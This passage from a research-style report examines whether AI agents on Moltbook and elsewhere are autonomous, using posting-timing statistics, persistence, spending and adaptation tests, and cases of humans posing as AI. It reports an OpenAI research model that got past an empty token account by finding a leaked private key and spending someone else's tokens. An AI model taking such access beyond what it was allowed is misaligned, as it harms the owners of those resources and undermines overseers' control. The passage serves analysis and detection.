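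It is also compatible with substantial human control. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to a "programmable persona". An owner who writes "spread the crab religion" into such a file never has to prompt the agent again. The agent will post about the religion on schedule, and no timing test will trace those posts to the owner.

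Analysts could also use the same timestamps to check whether an account's intervals cluster at multiples of one cycle. An agent that wakes every four hours and often skips a turn leaves intervals of about 4, 8 or 12 hours, whereas a person can send prompts at any time. This test would detect a schedule even when *q* is low, but it would not separate agents from scripts either.

### The outage as a test of the method

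Li had no ground-truth labels showing which posts were prompted. The method also leaves out the 82% of authors who posted fewer than five times.

Li also compared the timing of posts with their content. In an earlier version of the data, authors with irregular timing wrote somewhat more promotional and task-like posts, which Li took as support for the method. That association disappeared in the full dataset, where Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04. Li replies that content and timing measure different things, since an agent may advertise unprompted and a person may prompt an agent to write about philosophy. That is reasonable, but it means that content can no longer support the timing method.

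The validation therefore rests mainly on a natural experiment, an event that no researcher arranged and that affects prompted and unprompted agents differently. A security breach forced Moltbook offline, and the site reset every agent's login token before it came back. Li found that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site's return had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and took this to confirm that the coefficient picks out agents run by people.

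The meaning of an early return depends on which agents could come back without help. After a plain outage, scheduled agents should reappear at their next wake-up, ahead of most people. If every agent needs its owner to log it in again, the agents with attentive owners should return first. Li writes in the introduction that all agents had to log in again. In the methods section, though, Li writes that people had to restore access if they wanted to resume prompting, and that some activity persisted through autonomous agents alone, which suggests that unprompted agents kept their access. The result makes sense only if every agent needed its owner. Even then, it shows that the owner was paying attention, and an attentive owner may still let the agent write its own posts.

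Li also uses the restart to argue in the opposite direction. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before the outage to 0.14% afterwards because, Li argues, material that depended on people disappeared when they had to log in again. But these same people are supposed to have come back first, and anti-human posts may just have gone out of fashion.

Li says the site shut down at 17:35 UTC on January 31 and restarted at 13:25 on February 3, 67 hours and 50 minutes later, but gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours. A shutdown on February 1, the date in Li's introduction, would fit 44 hours. It would also fit *Hacking Moltbook*, an account of the breach by the cloud security company Wiz, whose researchers could still edit live posts at 00:31 on February 1. But neither date explains why Li counts 101 comments from the comment farm on February 2, when the site should have been down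 all day. Zerhoudi and colleagues also report a spike in activity on that date. Li, who finished the paper in under three weeks, warns that errors may remain.

More seriously, the outage itself distorts the coefficient. Li's stated method removes intervals under a second but not the long gap while the site was down. An agent that posted every four hours for the whole two weeks, apart from a 44-hour outage, would have 73 intervals of 4 hours and one of 44. Its coefficient would be 1.02, so Li's method would class it as prompted. A longer outage or a shorter cycle would raise the coefficient further, and the distortion would be small only for agents that posted about once a day or less.

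Authors who joined after the restart have no such gap. Most of the authors who posted in the first six hours were probably returning, so many would have looked irregular whoever was running them. The overall figure of 36.9% also appears to come from the earlier version of the data. In the full dataset, 54.8% of authors are irregular, which narrows the contrast.

Li has published the code, so anyone can rerun the analysis to check how much of the effect remains. The rerun would have to leave out every interval that spans the outage and treat the days before and after February 5 separately. It could use either Li's data or the collection released with *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026), which holds 232,000 posts from the site's first 12 days.

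### Could anyone tell who wrote what?

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how manipulation spreads online, examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days before Li's work. Li quotes its judgment that authorship was "fundamentally ambiguous" between people and AI, and objects that the institute treated the difficulty of telling them apart as a conclusion.

Wiz's findings mostly support the institute. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the exposed database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook didn't limit how many accounts one person could register or check that an "agent" was an AI. A person could post as an agent with one simple web request. The database also exposed every agent's login key, so for a time a stranger could have posted from any agent's account. An irregular post from that period could have come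 from the agent, its owner or an intruder.

The ratio of 88 to 1 counts registered accounts, however, and most of those never posted. Li's 55,932 posting agents belonged to 18,651 owner accounts, or about three agents per owner.

Later studies disagree about how far to trust the site's label. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that every participant is an agent and that no human users are in the loop. Wiz's report makes that assumption hard to defend. *When Agents Talk* describes people bypassing Moltbook's agent verification to run high-volume spam campaigns.

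Zerhoudi and colleagues disagree most sharply with Li. They calculated the coefficient for the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting near the end of their 40 days of data. Of these, 99 were irregular, with coefficients well above 0.7. Li would suspect a person behind many such accounts, but Zerhoudi and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion because the agents worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses. The busiest performed 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than anyone can type. The two measurements differ somewhat, since Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments and Li did not, but a machine can clearly produce a high coefficient.

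The size of the intervals therefore matters as much as their spread. Gaps of a few milliseconds rule out a person typing each message, while gaps of half an hour to ten hours could come from a person or from an agent that often skips its turn. Zerhoudi and colleagues think the bursts look more like scripts sending requests in batches than like agents reading and replying, so the bursts do not prove that a model was at work.

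Timing across the whole site is even weaker evidence. Tunguz crawled nearly 100,000 posts, found that the volume of posting hardly changed with the hour of the day, and remarked that AI agents don't sleep. Steady posting is consistent with automation, but people spread over many time zones would also produce it.

Changes to Moltbook's instructions may offer a better natural experiment than the outage. An agent that fetches its checklist from the site should change its behavior soon after the checklist changes, while a fixed script or a person prompting by hand should carry on as before. Around March 1, Moltbook rewrote the checklist and told agents not to post merely because some time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616, and attribute the drop to the new instruction. If they are right, much of the posting came from agents following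 the site's instructions rather than from people prompting them.

However, these figures are averages for the whole site, so they don't show which accounts followed the new schedule. They also cover only four days after the change, and Moltbook rewrote other parts of the checklist at the same time. Comparing each account's timing before and after the change would come closer to identifying individual scheduled agents, although some might still be following an old copy of the schedule saved on their own machines.

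The institute's conclusion has held up better than Li's for individual posts and accounts. It seems too pessimistic about the site as a whole, though, because the response to the new checklist gives at least some idea of how much activity was automatic.

### What a labelled experiment would need

Li suggests that future researchers run controlled experiments in which they know which agents somebody is prompting. Some work has taken small steps in that direction. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander connected one agent of his own to the site and found that its posts read much like the others. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) put agents on Moltbook with known instructions, and told some of them to act on their own judgment without waiting for human input. A test of the timing method also needs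 a record of what triggered each post.

Owners' computers may already hold a record of what triggered a post. OpenClaw marks scheduled runs internally, and its transcripts can preserve those marks, so volunteers could donate logs that show whether a post followed a scheduled wake-up or a message. A log of wake-ups alone would not be enough, because an owner can also trigger a wake-up by hand.

An experiment would need at least these kinds of account:

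- agents that run on the heartbeat alone, some with neutral instructions and some with orders to promote a theme
- agents on the heartbeat whose owners also prompt them now and then
- agents that post only when their owners prompt them
- agents that receive prompts from a timer
- scripts with no model, both regular and deliberately irregular
- people posting by hand through an agent's account

Researchers would have to vary the model, the wake-up interval and the active hours, or they might measure only one default setting. Ordinary owners should prompt their own agents, since laboratory staff working through a list of prompts would probably keep office hours. Whoever classifies the accounts should see only what an outsider sees. Researchers should report sensitivity and specificity separately for each kind of account, because a method may be good at recognising constant prompting but useless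 for detecting a single prompted post.

The test sample need not be huge. If the method wrongly flags none of 60 unprompted agents, its true error rate is probably below 5%, by the same rule of dividing three by the number of trials. The 60 agents would need different owners, because agents that share an owner are likely to share settings.

The experiment should also include planned interruptions. Researchers could block a random half of the agents for a day and then restore access, and block the other half for the same day but require a new login from the owner. The first group would show how quickly scheduled agents return by themselves, and the second how quickly owners notice that something is wrong. Moltbook's outage mixed the two. (Whether an agent could keep going after its owner had disappeared is a separate matter, and would need a much longer test.)

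## Persistence, spending and adaptation as tests of independence

An agent that nobody prompts may still depend on an operator who pays for the server, renews the logins and can delete the program. People who believe that an agent is independent therefore tend to point to other signs of autonomy: it kept running after its operator had gone, it spends money without asking anyone, or it changes its behaviour when circumstances change. Ordinary software, often with no AI in it, passes a simple version of each of these tests. Stricter versions exclude most such software, but they require records that outsiders seldom have.

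An agent can also be rogue without being independent. OpenAI was running the agents that traded messages on public wikis, so they would fail any test of independence, yet for weeks nobody effectively controlled them. These tests are mainly useful for telling whether an agent still has an operator, and much less useful for telling whether it is defying one.

### Running on after the operator has gone

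Conficker is a *worm*, a program that copies itself between computers. By 2010 it had infected millions of Windows machines and joined them into a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of web addresses and tried to contact them for commands, as International Business Times explained. Defenders *sinkholed* the botnet by taking over these addresses, so that the machines contacted them instead of the attackers. Six years later, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten) found nearly a million machines still infected, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet. The worm was still spreading in 2017, when the security company Trend Micro counted 2,564,618 infections, according to CyberScoop (2017).

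A program with no operator and no language model can run for years and even multiply. Conficker did this without having to overcome any obstacles, because it survived on old machines that nobody had patched and used electricity supplied by its victims. A scheduled job can persist because somebody rents a server a year in advance and forgets about it, leaving the job to run until the rental lapses.

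A stricter test is whether the agent gets past an obstacle that only an operator would normally clear, such as an expired credential, an unpaid bill or a closed account. Nobody should have arranged a remedy in advance, because plenty of ordinary software renews its own login tokens, and a stored card can keep paying the hosting bill for as long as the bank accepts it. It would be much stronger evidence of independence if a host closed an agent's account and the agent then found another host, opened an account there, moved its files and kept running.

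Even then, an investigator would have to check that the operator hadn't done the work. Moltbook's reset of every login token was the right kind of obstacle, but the public data don't show who got each agent past it. build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* describes a hosting platform on which each agent pays its own running costs from a deposit. At a zero balance the agent can no longer wake, but if its owner tops up the wallet within 24 hours, it resumes at the next cycle. Its return is a sign that an owner is still there, though somebody who could see only the agent's posts stop and restart might think it had survived on its own.

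Most of the documented agents stop at the first such obstacle. build or die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 that have stopped, some marked "user killed". nous-origin's *Network Post-Mortem* describes a group of five supposedly autonomous agents, one of which was still running. It quotes one agent as saying of its operators, "if they stop caring, we die". Most of the operators stopped running their agents after somebody drained 1.365 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) from the group's funds.

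Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes a system that overcame an obstacle of this kind, an internal OpenAI research model that ran out of test tokens during a coding task. A person would normally have fetched more, but the model searched 362 developer-generated wallet addresses, found a usable private key, and spent another person's tokens on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network. The tokens had no market value, though OpenAI still classed this as unauthorised use. The case is good evidence that current models can get past an empty account, but because this model still had an operator, it is no evidence that one has done so after losing its operator.

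Losing an account is probably a harder obstacle for an agent than being unable to pay its bills. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which sorts agents into levels of independence, notes that an agent with plenty of money can still depend on a single host or on an account that requires proof of identity. Anyone who shuts down that host disables the agent.

### When did the operator leave?

The persistence test starts on the day the operator is lost, which can be hard to determine. Conficker has at least four candidates. On April 1, 2009, the infected machines received a slight update, followed by brief attempts to sell fake antivirus software and then months of silence. A year later, Prince (2010), in *Conficker*, quoted the security researcher Mikko Hypponen, who thought it was now a "headless botnet". Meanwhile, a working group of defenders had cut the link between the operators and their machines,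 which forced the operators to give up, according to Elektor's *Abandoned Zombies Haunt the Net*. Police in several countries made arrests over the fake antivirus scheme in 2011.

These dates mark the last known order, an expert's opinion, the cut-off of the operators' ability to give orders, and the loss of some people who may have given them. The cut-off matters most for a test of independence, because until then the operators could have stepped in and may have chosen not to. Even a cut-off can be temporary. Asghari and colleagues, as Elektor quotes them, describe the takedown of another botnet, GameoverZeus, as more of a tug of war than a final blow.

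An analyst can seldom name the day an AI agent lost its operator but can often narrow the range of dates. In an invented case, an operator last logs in to change an agent's instructions on March 3. The operator's bank card expires on March 31, the server is prepaid until June 30, and the agent is still posting on July 20. The operator was still present on March 3, so any loss came later. A forgotten script on a prepaid machine could explain all the activity up to June 30. After that date somebody or something paid for the server, and investigating that payment is a better use of the analyst's time than studying four months of posts.

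Only an event that prevents the operator from stepping in, such as an arrest, a death or the destruction of the only key, gives a latest possible date for the loss; silence of any length does not. If an operator has intervened once a week on average, at random times, the probability of three silent weeks is *e*⁻³, or about 5%, and of six silent weeks about 0.2%. Six silent weeks would therefore be good evidence that something had changed, but the change could be that the agent now works well enough to be left alone, or that the operator has moved to a channel the analyst can't see.

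Conficker's operators were also silent, but International Business Times pointed out that the keys to command the botnet still existed somewhere. Dark Reading reported that researchers waited more than a year before calling the botnet dead rather than dormant.

A recent case shows how easily people mistake a quiet operator for a missing one. According to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a Japanese research team gave six AI agents $600 each and "walked away", and one of them, Sami, was still supporting itself five months on. Posts under the agent's own name contradict the claim that it supported itself. *Week 1* (sami openlife, 2026) gives its starting date as March 27, 2026 and confirms the $600. A later post on its blog, samiopenlife, says that it spent $2,370 and earned $50 over 79 days, and that it depends on a continuing budget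 of $30 a day.

At $30 a day, $600 lasts 20 days. The $2,370 is exactly 79 times $30, so it may be the total allowance rather than a metered cost. If the agent did spend it, somebody must have supplied at least $1,720 beyond the original $600 and the $50 it earned. The team's paper, *OpenLife* (2026), also mentions tasks that the researchers assigned. They seem to have stayed involved, both assigning work and paying the agent's costs.

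### Who funded the wallet, and who can empty it?

Plenty of software spends money without a person approving each payment. Trading bots buy and sell all day, and *smart contracts*, programs stored on a blockchain, pay out whenever their conditions are met. Software can also rent servers without using a language model, although people often treat renting a server as a sure sign of an autonomous AI. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes servers that buy and set up further servers, guided only by economic parameters inherited from the parent. The designers ran the code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server rental market, as a step towards full live deployment. If the system works once deployed, it will pay for itself and reproduce by following fixed rules.

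Payment is even weaker evidence with agents, because they are usually spending someone else's money. The agent that rented five servers to scan a hobbyist network had no approval to do so, but it used its owner's account.

Most claims about self-supporting agents involve cryptocurrency. A crypto wallet is essentially a private key, a secret number used to sign payments from a matching public address. Anyone can read the payments on the blockchain, but a valid signature proves only that the signer had the key. A person and an agent can both hold copies, and the blockchain doesn't record copying. An agent's wallet is therefore little evidence of independence until an investigator knows who funded it, who holds the key, who can withdraw money, and whether the purchases keep the agent running.

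Truth Terminal, a chatbot account created by Andy Ayrey, is the most famous agent with a wallet. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) reports that the investor sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin and that it endorsed the cryptocurrency GOAT only after the coin's launch, although a story had spread that the bot launched it. The article also notes that Ayrey admitted the bot was semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion. According to IQ.wiki, its holdings, including 1.93 million GOAT tokens, were at one point worth more than $832,000.

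For Truth Terminal, the answer to all four questions is people. The money came from Andreessen and other investors. DL News reported that Ayrey confirmed creating the bitcoin wallet and appeared to have created another that received GOAT. IQ.wiki quotes Ayrey as saying the wallet "is managed by me". On withdrawals, Jakobson reported in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that the founder had sold the bot's holdings of another token in a private sale. The founder made the sale, though it may well have been for the bot's benefit. Truth Terminal's posts probably did move a market, but influencing a market doesn't make the bot independent.

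A smaller example comes from Dutch AI Agency (2026), a group of agents in what its page calls a survival experiment. The wallet's private key is stored on a single laptop, and a human operator named Leon can message all the agents at once. On May 4, 2026, a transfer moved 113.89 USDC (a stablecoin designed to stay worth one dollar) out of the wallet, leaving less than a tenth of a cent. The blockchain proves that the transfer happened, but an investigator would need to know about the laptop to determine who could have made it.

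### The Automaton and the break-even point

Conway Research makes the boldest claims for *Automaton*, its free harness from 2026. According to its documentation, the AI can earn its own existence and replicate, with "No human operator required". Its creator, Sigil Wen, argued in an interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2026) that an AI with a wallet can rent computers, buy web domains and pay for its own model without a person co-signing each step.

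The same documentation also describes a large role for a person. On the first run, a setup wizard asks for a name, the creator's address and a *genesis prompt*, the instruction that sets the agent's purpose. The creator gets commands for checking the agent's status, reading its logs and sending it money, and has "full audit rights" over its changes to its own code. The agent stops when its balance reaches zero. These details are consistent with the claim that nobody approves each step, but they contradict the claim that there is no operator, because whoever installs an Automaton and writes its genesis prompt is the operator.

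The wallet is slightly better evidence of independence than Truth Terminal's, because the program generates the key itself and the purchases keep the agent running. But a person who controls the machine could presumably read the key off it. A key sealed in hardware that even the machine's owner can't open would be stronger evidence, if outsiders could check the seal. The agents also depend on Conway's cloud service, for which Wen was buying physical servers.

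Whether an agent can pay its way is an accounting matter. *Self-Sovereign Agent* calls an agent self-funding when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its operating cost:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

Inference is the cost of running the model, and retries are the money lost on failed attempts. Sami earned $50 over 79 days, or 63 cents a day, about 2% of its budget. In *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, vmxd examined an agent whose makers promised that it could earn enough to keep itself running. It completed 276 goals in 14 days and earned nothing.

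*Surviving as an AI Agent* (Tiphis), which is presented as the work of an Automaton-style agent called Fortune Cat, is more hopeful. It lists "Revenue Models That Actually Work" but gives no revenue figure. It does include a remaining balance of about $7.61, a count of 371 worker agents that have all stopped, and an address for tips. Nobody has shown that the agent wrote the article, and a person hoping for tips could have written all of it. In a February 2026 post reported by ForkLog (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected to Wen's project, partly because he thought such agents currently produce "slop" instead of solving useful problems. If he's right, that would also explain why so few strangers pay them.

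An agent that doesn't break even can still run for a long time. At Sami's $30 a day, $832,000 would last about 76 years. A lucky or generously funded agent could outlast its operator without earning anything, if nobody else could empty the wallet. So who can withdraw the money matters more than where it came from.

### What the payment ledgers can show

Promoters of agent commerce often cite totals rather than single agents. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigators TRM Labs, describes four standards that companies have built to help agents pay. Google's AP2 provides a way to verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase, ACP from OpenAI and Stripe lets people buy within a conversation with an assistant, and MPP from Stripe and Tempo handles payments between machines. The most widely adopted is x402, which makes payment part of a web request.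 A program requests data, the server responds with a price, and the program repeats the request with a signed permission to take the money. An intermediary called a *facilitator* then records the payment on a blockchain and covers the fee.

x402 doesn't require an agent. A scheduled script can go through the same steps, and Hodge notes that it leaves an identical record. Hodge found about $52.7 million in x402 payments since May 2025. Removing wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.62 million. A permissive test counted as an agent any payer who made small payments of varying size through a facilitator, which put agents' share at 7.5%, or about $1.9 million. A strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to have registered as an agent or to have paid more than one seller. This reduced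 the share to 0.6%, or about $150,000.

Both figures rest on the assumption that agents shop around while scripts pay the same price repeatedly. Hodge admits that this test could miss agents with a single purpose. It could also count a script that buys from two shops with changing prices as an agent, so the true figure could be below even 0.6%.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, made no attempt to separate agents from scripts. They asked whether the money ever reaches anyone new. Many of the usual signs of fake trading are useless here, because honest agents also pay automatically, often, and in tiny identical amounts. The researchers instead traced 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain over 280 days:

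1. They identified the real payer from the signature, since the facilitator's address is the one that submits the transaction.
2. They looked up who had funded the payers' wallets, and where the recipients sent their takings.
3. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual funder, or whose addresses had the same improbable ending.
4. They checked whether each payment left its group.

About 21% of the payments were circular, with wallets paying themselves or money moving around a fully closed group. Another 64% stayed inside a linked group, and only 15% reached anyone outside. One operator's funder put in $10,000 and seeded 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which sent 98% of what it received back to the funder. The total value of independent commerce is between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The range is wide because payments to unknown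 recipients could be real purchases or undetected circular payments.

For a single suspicious agent, tracing transactions is more useful than totalling them, because it can show who funded a wallet and where the proceeds went. A shared funder is weak evidence of a shared controller, as Ling and colleagues stress, because companies that look after many customers' agents also fund them from one account. Proceeds that flow back to the funder are much stronger evidence. But even a payment to a real outside seller doesn't show whom the agent was acting for, because a delegated agent buying data for its owner leaves the same record as an ownerless agent buying data for itself.

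A strict spending test would therefore require sufficient funds that the operator can no longer take back, a key that no person can use, no withdrawals for anyone's benefit, and purchases that keep the agent running. The seedbox servers might one day meet all four conditions, so the test also needs evidence that a model is choosing what to buy.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

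"It adapts" is the vaguest of the three claims, but it has the best available definition. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. Because the definition concerns what a system would do under other conditions, observing it under present ones can't establish whether it is an agent.

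Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. Heading right gets the cheese if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

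P(cheese | right) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Heading left succeeds only 30% of the time. If *q* changes to 0.1, the cheese is usually on the left, and heading left becomes the better choice, with a 70% chance of success. If *q* stays the same but *p* falls to 0.25, the mouse usually slides the wrong way, so heading left is the best way to reach the right-hand square and again has a 70% chance of success. A real mouse that finds out about either change will switch to heading left. A clockwork mouse that always heads right does just as well as the real one at first, and looks just as purposeful, but it keeps heading right after either change.

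The mouse has to learn that the cheese has moved, either by being told or through repeated trials. If somebody moves the cheese secretly and only once, the real mouse will go the wrong way too, so the experiment can't distinguish it from a fake one.

Kenton and colleagues also separate goals from means. Roughly, the experimenter changes how an outcome comes about while preventing that outcome from leading to anything further. If the system's choices still respond to the change, it pursues the outcome for its own sake; otherwise, the outcome was only a means to something else. For example, an intruder that stops collecting passwords after learning that they open nothing wanted the access they would have provided. If it keeps collecting them, it either wants the passwords themselves or is a script.

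A thermostat fails the definition because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by trial and error the same way, because the policy is frozen after training. A language model's weights are frozen too, but an agent built on it reads the result of each action before choosing the next, so it can often respond to a change within a single session. Such an agent seems to qualify without its creation process, at least for changes it can read about.

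Malware can also vary without adapting. Some malicious programs rewrite their own code with every copy so that no two look alike to a virus scanner, but they follow a fixed procedure that runs whether or not anyone is scanning. The Conficker worm generated a new list of addresses each day to contact for orders. After defenders took over the addresses, infected machines kept contacting them for years, even though no orders came, because the worm couldn't do anything else. It could adapt only through its authors, who eventually stopped releasing new variants.

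Some AI agents also have parts that work like a thermostat. As its balance falls, an Automaton switches to a cheaper model, slows its schedule and drops non-essential tasks. Its makers wrote these thresholds and responses in advance, though an observer could mistake them for worry about survival. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* has a better example of adaptation. An agent with a budget of 10,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) grouped its actions to save tokens and avoided plans that it judged would use too many. One with a million tokens surveyed its options thoroughly, opened an account on a tipping site and submitted five answers for a possible $10. It earned nothing, but its plan suited its larger budget. The comparison is still limited because the experimenter told the agents about their budgets. A fuller test would change what their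 actions achieve.

Adaptation can rule out a worm or a simple script, but not a hidden person, who also adapts. Kenton and colleagues call humans perhaps the most typical example of an agent.

### Changing a decoy's rules

Anyone who runs a honeypot can test for adaptation without touching an intruder's machine. The decoy should hold only invented data and have no route to anyone else's systems, and a lawyer should check the local rules on recording visitors before it goes live. The test could then go like this:

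1. Let visitors find a route that works, such as an invented password that opens an invented archive.
2. For a random half of them, change what the action does. The password now opens an empty folder, and a notice in plain English explains that the archive has moved and how to ask for access.
3. For the other half, make a sham change, such as a reworded notice that leaves the route working.
4. Record whether each visitor repeats the old action, leaves, or takes a new route that fits the new rules.
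5. Repeat with a different change, at random hours of the day and night.

The notice is needed because a visitor can't adapt to a change it can't discover. The sham change identifies visitors that vary their behaviour regardless of consequences, as shape-changing malware does. The real change must also be one a script's author wouldn't have foreseen, since a script needs only one line of code to try another password when the first fails. Even an agent may leave when the rules change, because it suspects a trap, so a failure to adapt is weak evidence that no model is present.

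The delay before the new behaviour helps to separate models from people. As with other decoys, if a suitable reply arrives faster than anyone could type it, that suggests a model. A long delay is hard to interpret because it could come from a person, an agent waiting for a person's approval, or an agent that runs every half-hour.

A visitor's working hours are more useful as evidence when the experimenter chooses when to make changes. Suppose the experimenter makes 12 changes at random hours, and the visitor responds sensibly to each within five minutes. Someone who sleeps eight hours a day would be awake for all 12 with a probability of (2/3)¹², or 0.8%. But a team working in shifts would pass this test easily, as would a person whose agent works through the night. A visitor who leaves every night-time change until nine in the morning is probably a person or is waiting for one, though a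 capable agent could keep office hours on purpose.

None of this reveals whose goal the visitor is pursuing, since a criminal's delegated agent should adapt as well as an ownerless one.

### Has anything passed all three?

The OpenLife agents faced the same problem of telling an autonomous agent from a person who prompts a model by hand and passes off the output as an agent's. *OpenLife* reports that Sami proposed a three-part "proof of life", which the other agents adopted. An agent would need a credential from getting through an authentication gateway unaided, a continuous record of running on its own budget, and signatures from established agents that recognise it as a continuing peer. The paper considers the signatures the hardest part to forge, which seems doubtful when one person can run dozens of accounts that vouch for one another. The budget record is no better as evidence if the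 money comes from people, as it does in Sami's case.

| Test | Simple version | What else passes it | Stricter version | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | It keeps running after its operator goes quiet | Worms such as Conficker, and scheduled jobs on prepaid servers | After a dated loss of its operator, it gets past an obstacle that nobody had arranged to clear | An agent whose silent operator is secretly helping |
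| Spending | It pays without a person approving each payment | Trading bots, smart contracts and self-copying servers | A model chooses purchases that keep it running, with money and a key that no person can use | An agent whose operator kept a hidden copy of the key |
| Adaptation | Its behaviour varies | Malware that changes its form, and programs with preset fallbacks | It changes its plan when an unforeseen change alters what its actions achieve, and not after a sham change | A hidden person, or any capable delegated agent |

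No documented case has passed the stricter versions of all three tests. Conficker kept running after it lost its operators, but it could not adapt or pay for anything. When its tokens ran out, OpenAI's research model replanned and found a way around the obstacle, but OpenAI was running it and the tokens belonged to someone else. Truth Terminal had enough money to last for decades, but Ayrey controlled it. An agent that passed all three tests would have no operator to report it, so the absence of a known case is only moderate evidence that none exists.

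Sami has come closest to supporting itself in public. Around its 79th day, it compiled its essays into a short book, and on its 85th day a stranger bought a copy for $5. This was the first income an OpenLife agent had earned outside an assigned task, and it covered four hours of Sami's running costs of $30 a day.

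## People posing as AI, scams and false flags

A person posing as an autonomous AI agent can pass most tests of autonomy, but faking takes effort, and few people would bother without something to gain. Analysts who know who would benefit from a fake can better judge how hard to look for one.

### Who gains from a fake rogue AI?

People marketing a product can gain customers by posing as AI agents. When Moltbook became famous, people shared screenshots of agents asking for private channels that humans could not read. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a researcher investigated the most viral screenshots. Two led to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps, and a third showed a post that didn't exist.

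The evidence about promoters of crypto tokens is weaker. The Biggish's *Moltbook's AI awakening is human-written prompts via REST API, not emergence* reports that a token called $MOLT rose 1,800% and that another, $CLAWD, reached a market value of $16 million. FastBull described fake tokens as rampant around ClawdBot, an earlier name for OpenClaw. People evidently made money from the excitement, but neither article identifies a promoter who staged a rogue agent to raise a token's price.

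The Hans India's *Moltbook's 'AI Uprising' Buzz Debunked* describes an attention-seeking hoax in which a bot claimed to have locked its owner out of their digital accounts. The supposed proof was an old Yahoo screenshot, so anyone who recognised it could refute the story without knowing anything about AI.

An intruder might pose as a rogue AI agent for deniability, because investigators who believe that nobody sent the agent have nobody to arrest. There is no public case of this, but hackers have long used other disguises. In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2017), an expert said that a state can invent a hacktivist group online and have it claim credit for an attack. An invented AI agent would serve the same purpose and might be harder to expose, since nobody expects it to have members or a past.

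A state might want the world to blame a rival's AI model for its own attack, but there is no public case of this. *False Flag Attacks Resurface in Cyber Warfare* (ClearanceJobs, 2021) describes the nearest precedent. The Russian espionage group Turla broke into an Iranian hacking group's network, stole its tools, and used them to enter networks in more than thirty countries. Investigators became suspicious because Turla mixed the Iranian tools with its own and because Iran had little reason to attack most of the victims.

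Framing a rival's AI could be much easier than what Turla did. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and every trace it leaves will be genuine. Correctly identifying the model would then support the false attribution.

A false flag can work even if experts see through it. The Cipher Brief argues that false flags may be meant less to fool intelligence services, which have other sources, than to weaken public confidence in attribution. If voters doubt who was responsible, their government will find it harder to respond.

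### Human labour sold as AI

Fraudsters have the clearest motive for posing as AI, and their cases are the best documented, though these involve ordinary products rather than rogue agents. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice sets out the allegations in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Nate promised to buy an item from any online shop with a single tap, with AI choosing the size and filling in the delivery and payment details. Saniger told investors that the app did this without human intervention, apart from some "edge cases".

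According to the prosecutors, the app automated "effectively zero percent" of purchases. Hundreds of contractors, mostly in a call centre in the Philippines, typed in the orders. Saniger raised more than $40 million. These remain accusations, and there is no public report of a verdict.

The alleged deception depended on keeping Nate's automation rate private. Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed it and told people the data were a trade secret. Customers saw only that their orders went through. A shop that recorded typing and mouse movements could have noticed that people were placing the orders, but it had no reason to check.

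A natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 produced better evidence that people were placing the orders. PhilSTAR Life quotes a passage of the indictment saying that the disaster created a backlog of purchases, and that Saniger allegedly had an employee open a second call centre in Romania as a backup. If software had been placing the orders, the disaster should have made little difference, unless the servers were also in the Philippines. Somebody who compared delivery delays with the news might have worked out where the labour was.

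That autumn Saniger also told his engineers to build bots to make some of the purchases, although he had earlier assured people that Nate did not use "dumb bots". From then on, an order presented as AI's work could have come from a person or a scripted bot. An investigator who found a script behind a few orders would have learned little about the rest.

In another case, Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that a jury convicted Japheth Dillman, who deceived investors by claiming that his company's automatic trading platform was running. His co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement.

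Nate also shows how much people will spend to fake automation. Hiring hundreds of people to do this would be absurd for a hoax account, but it may seem worth the expense when $40 million is at stake.

### Olympic Destroyer

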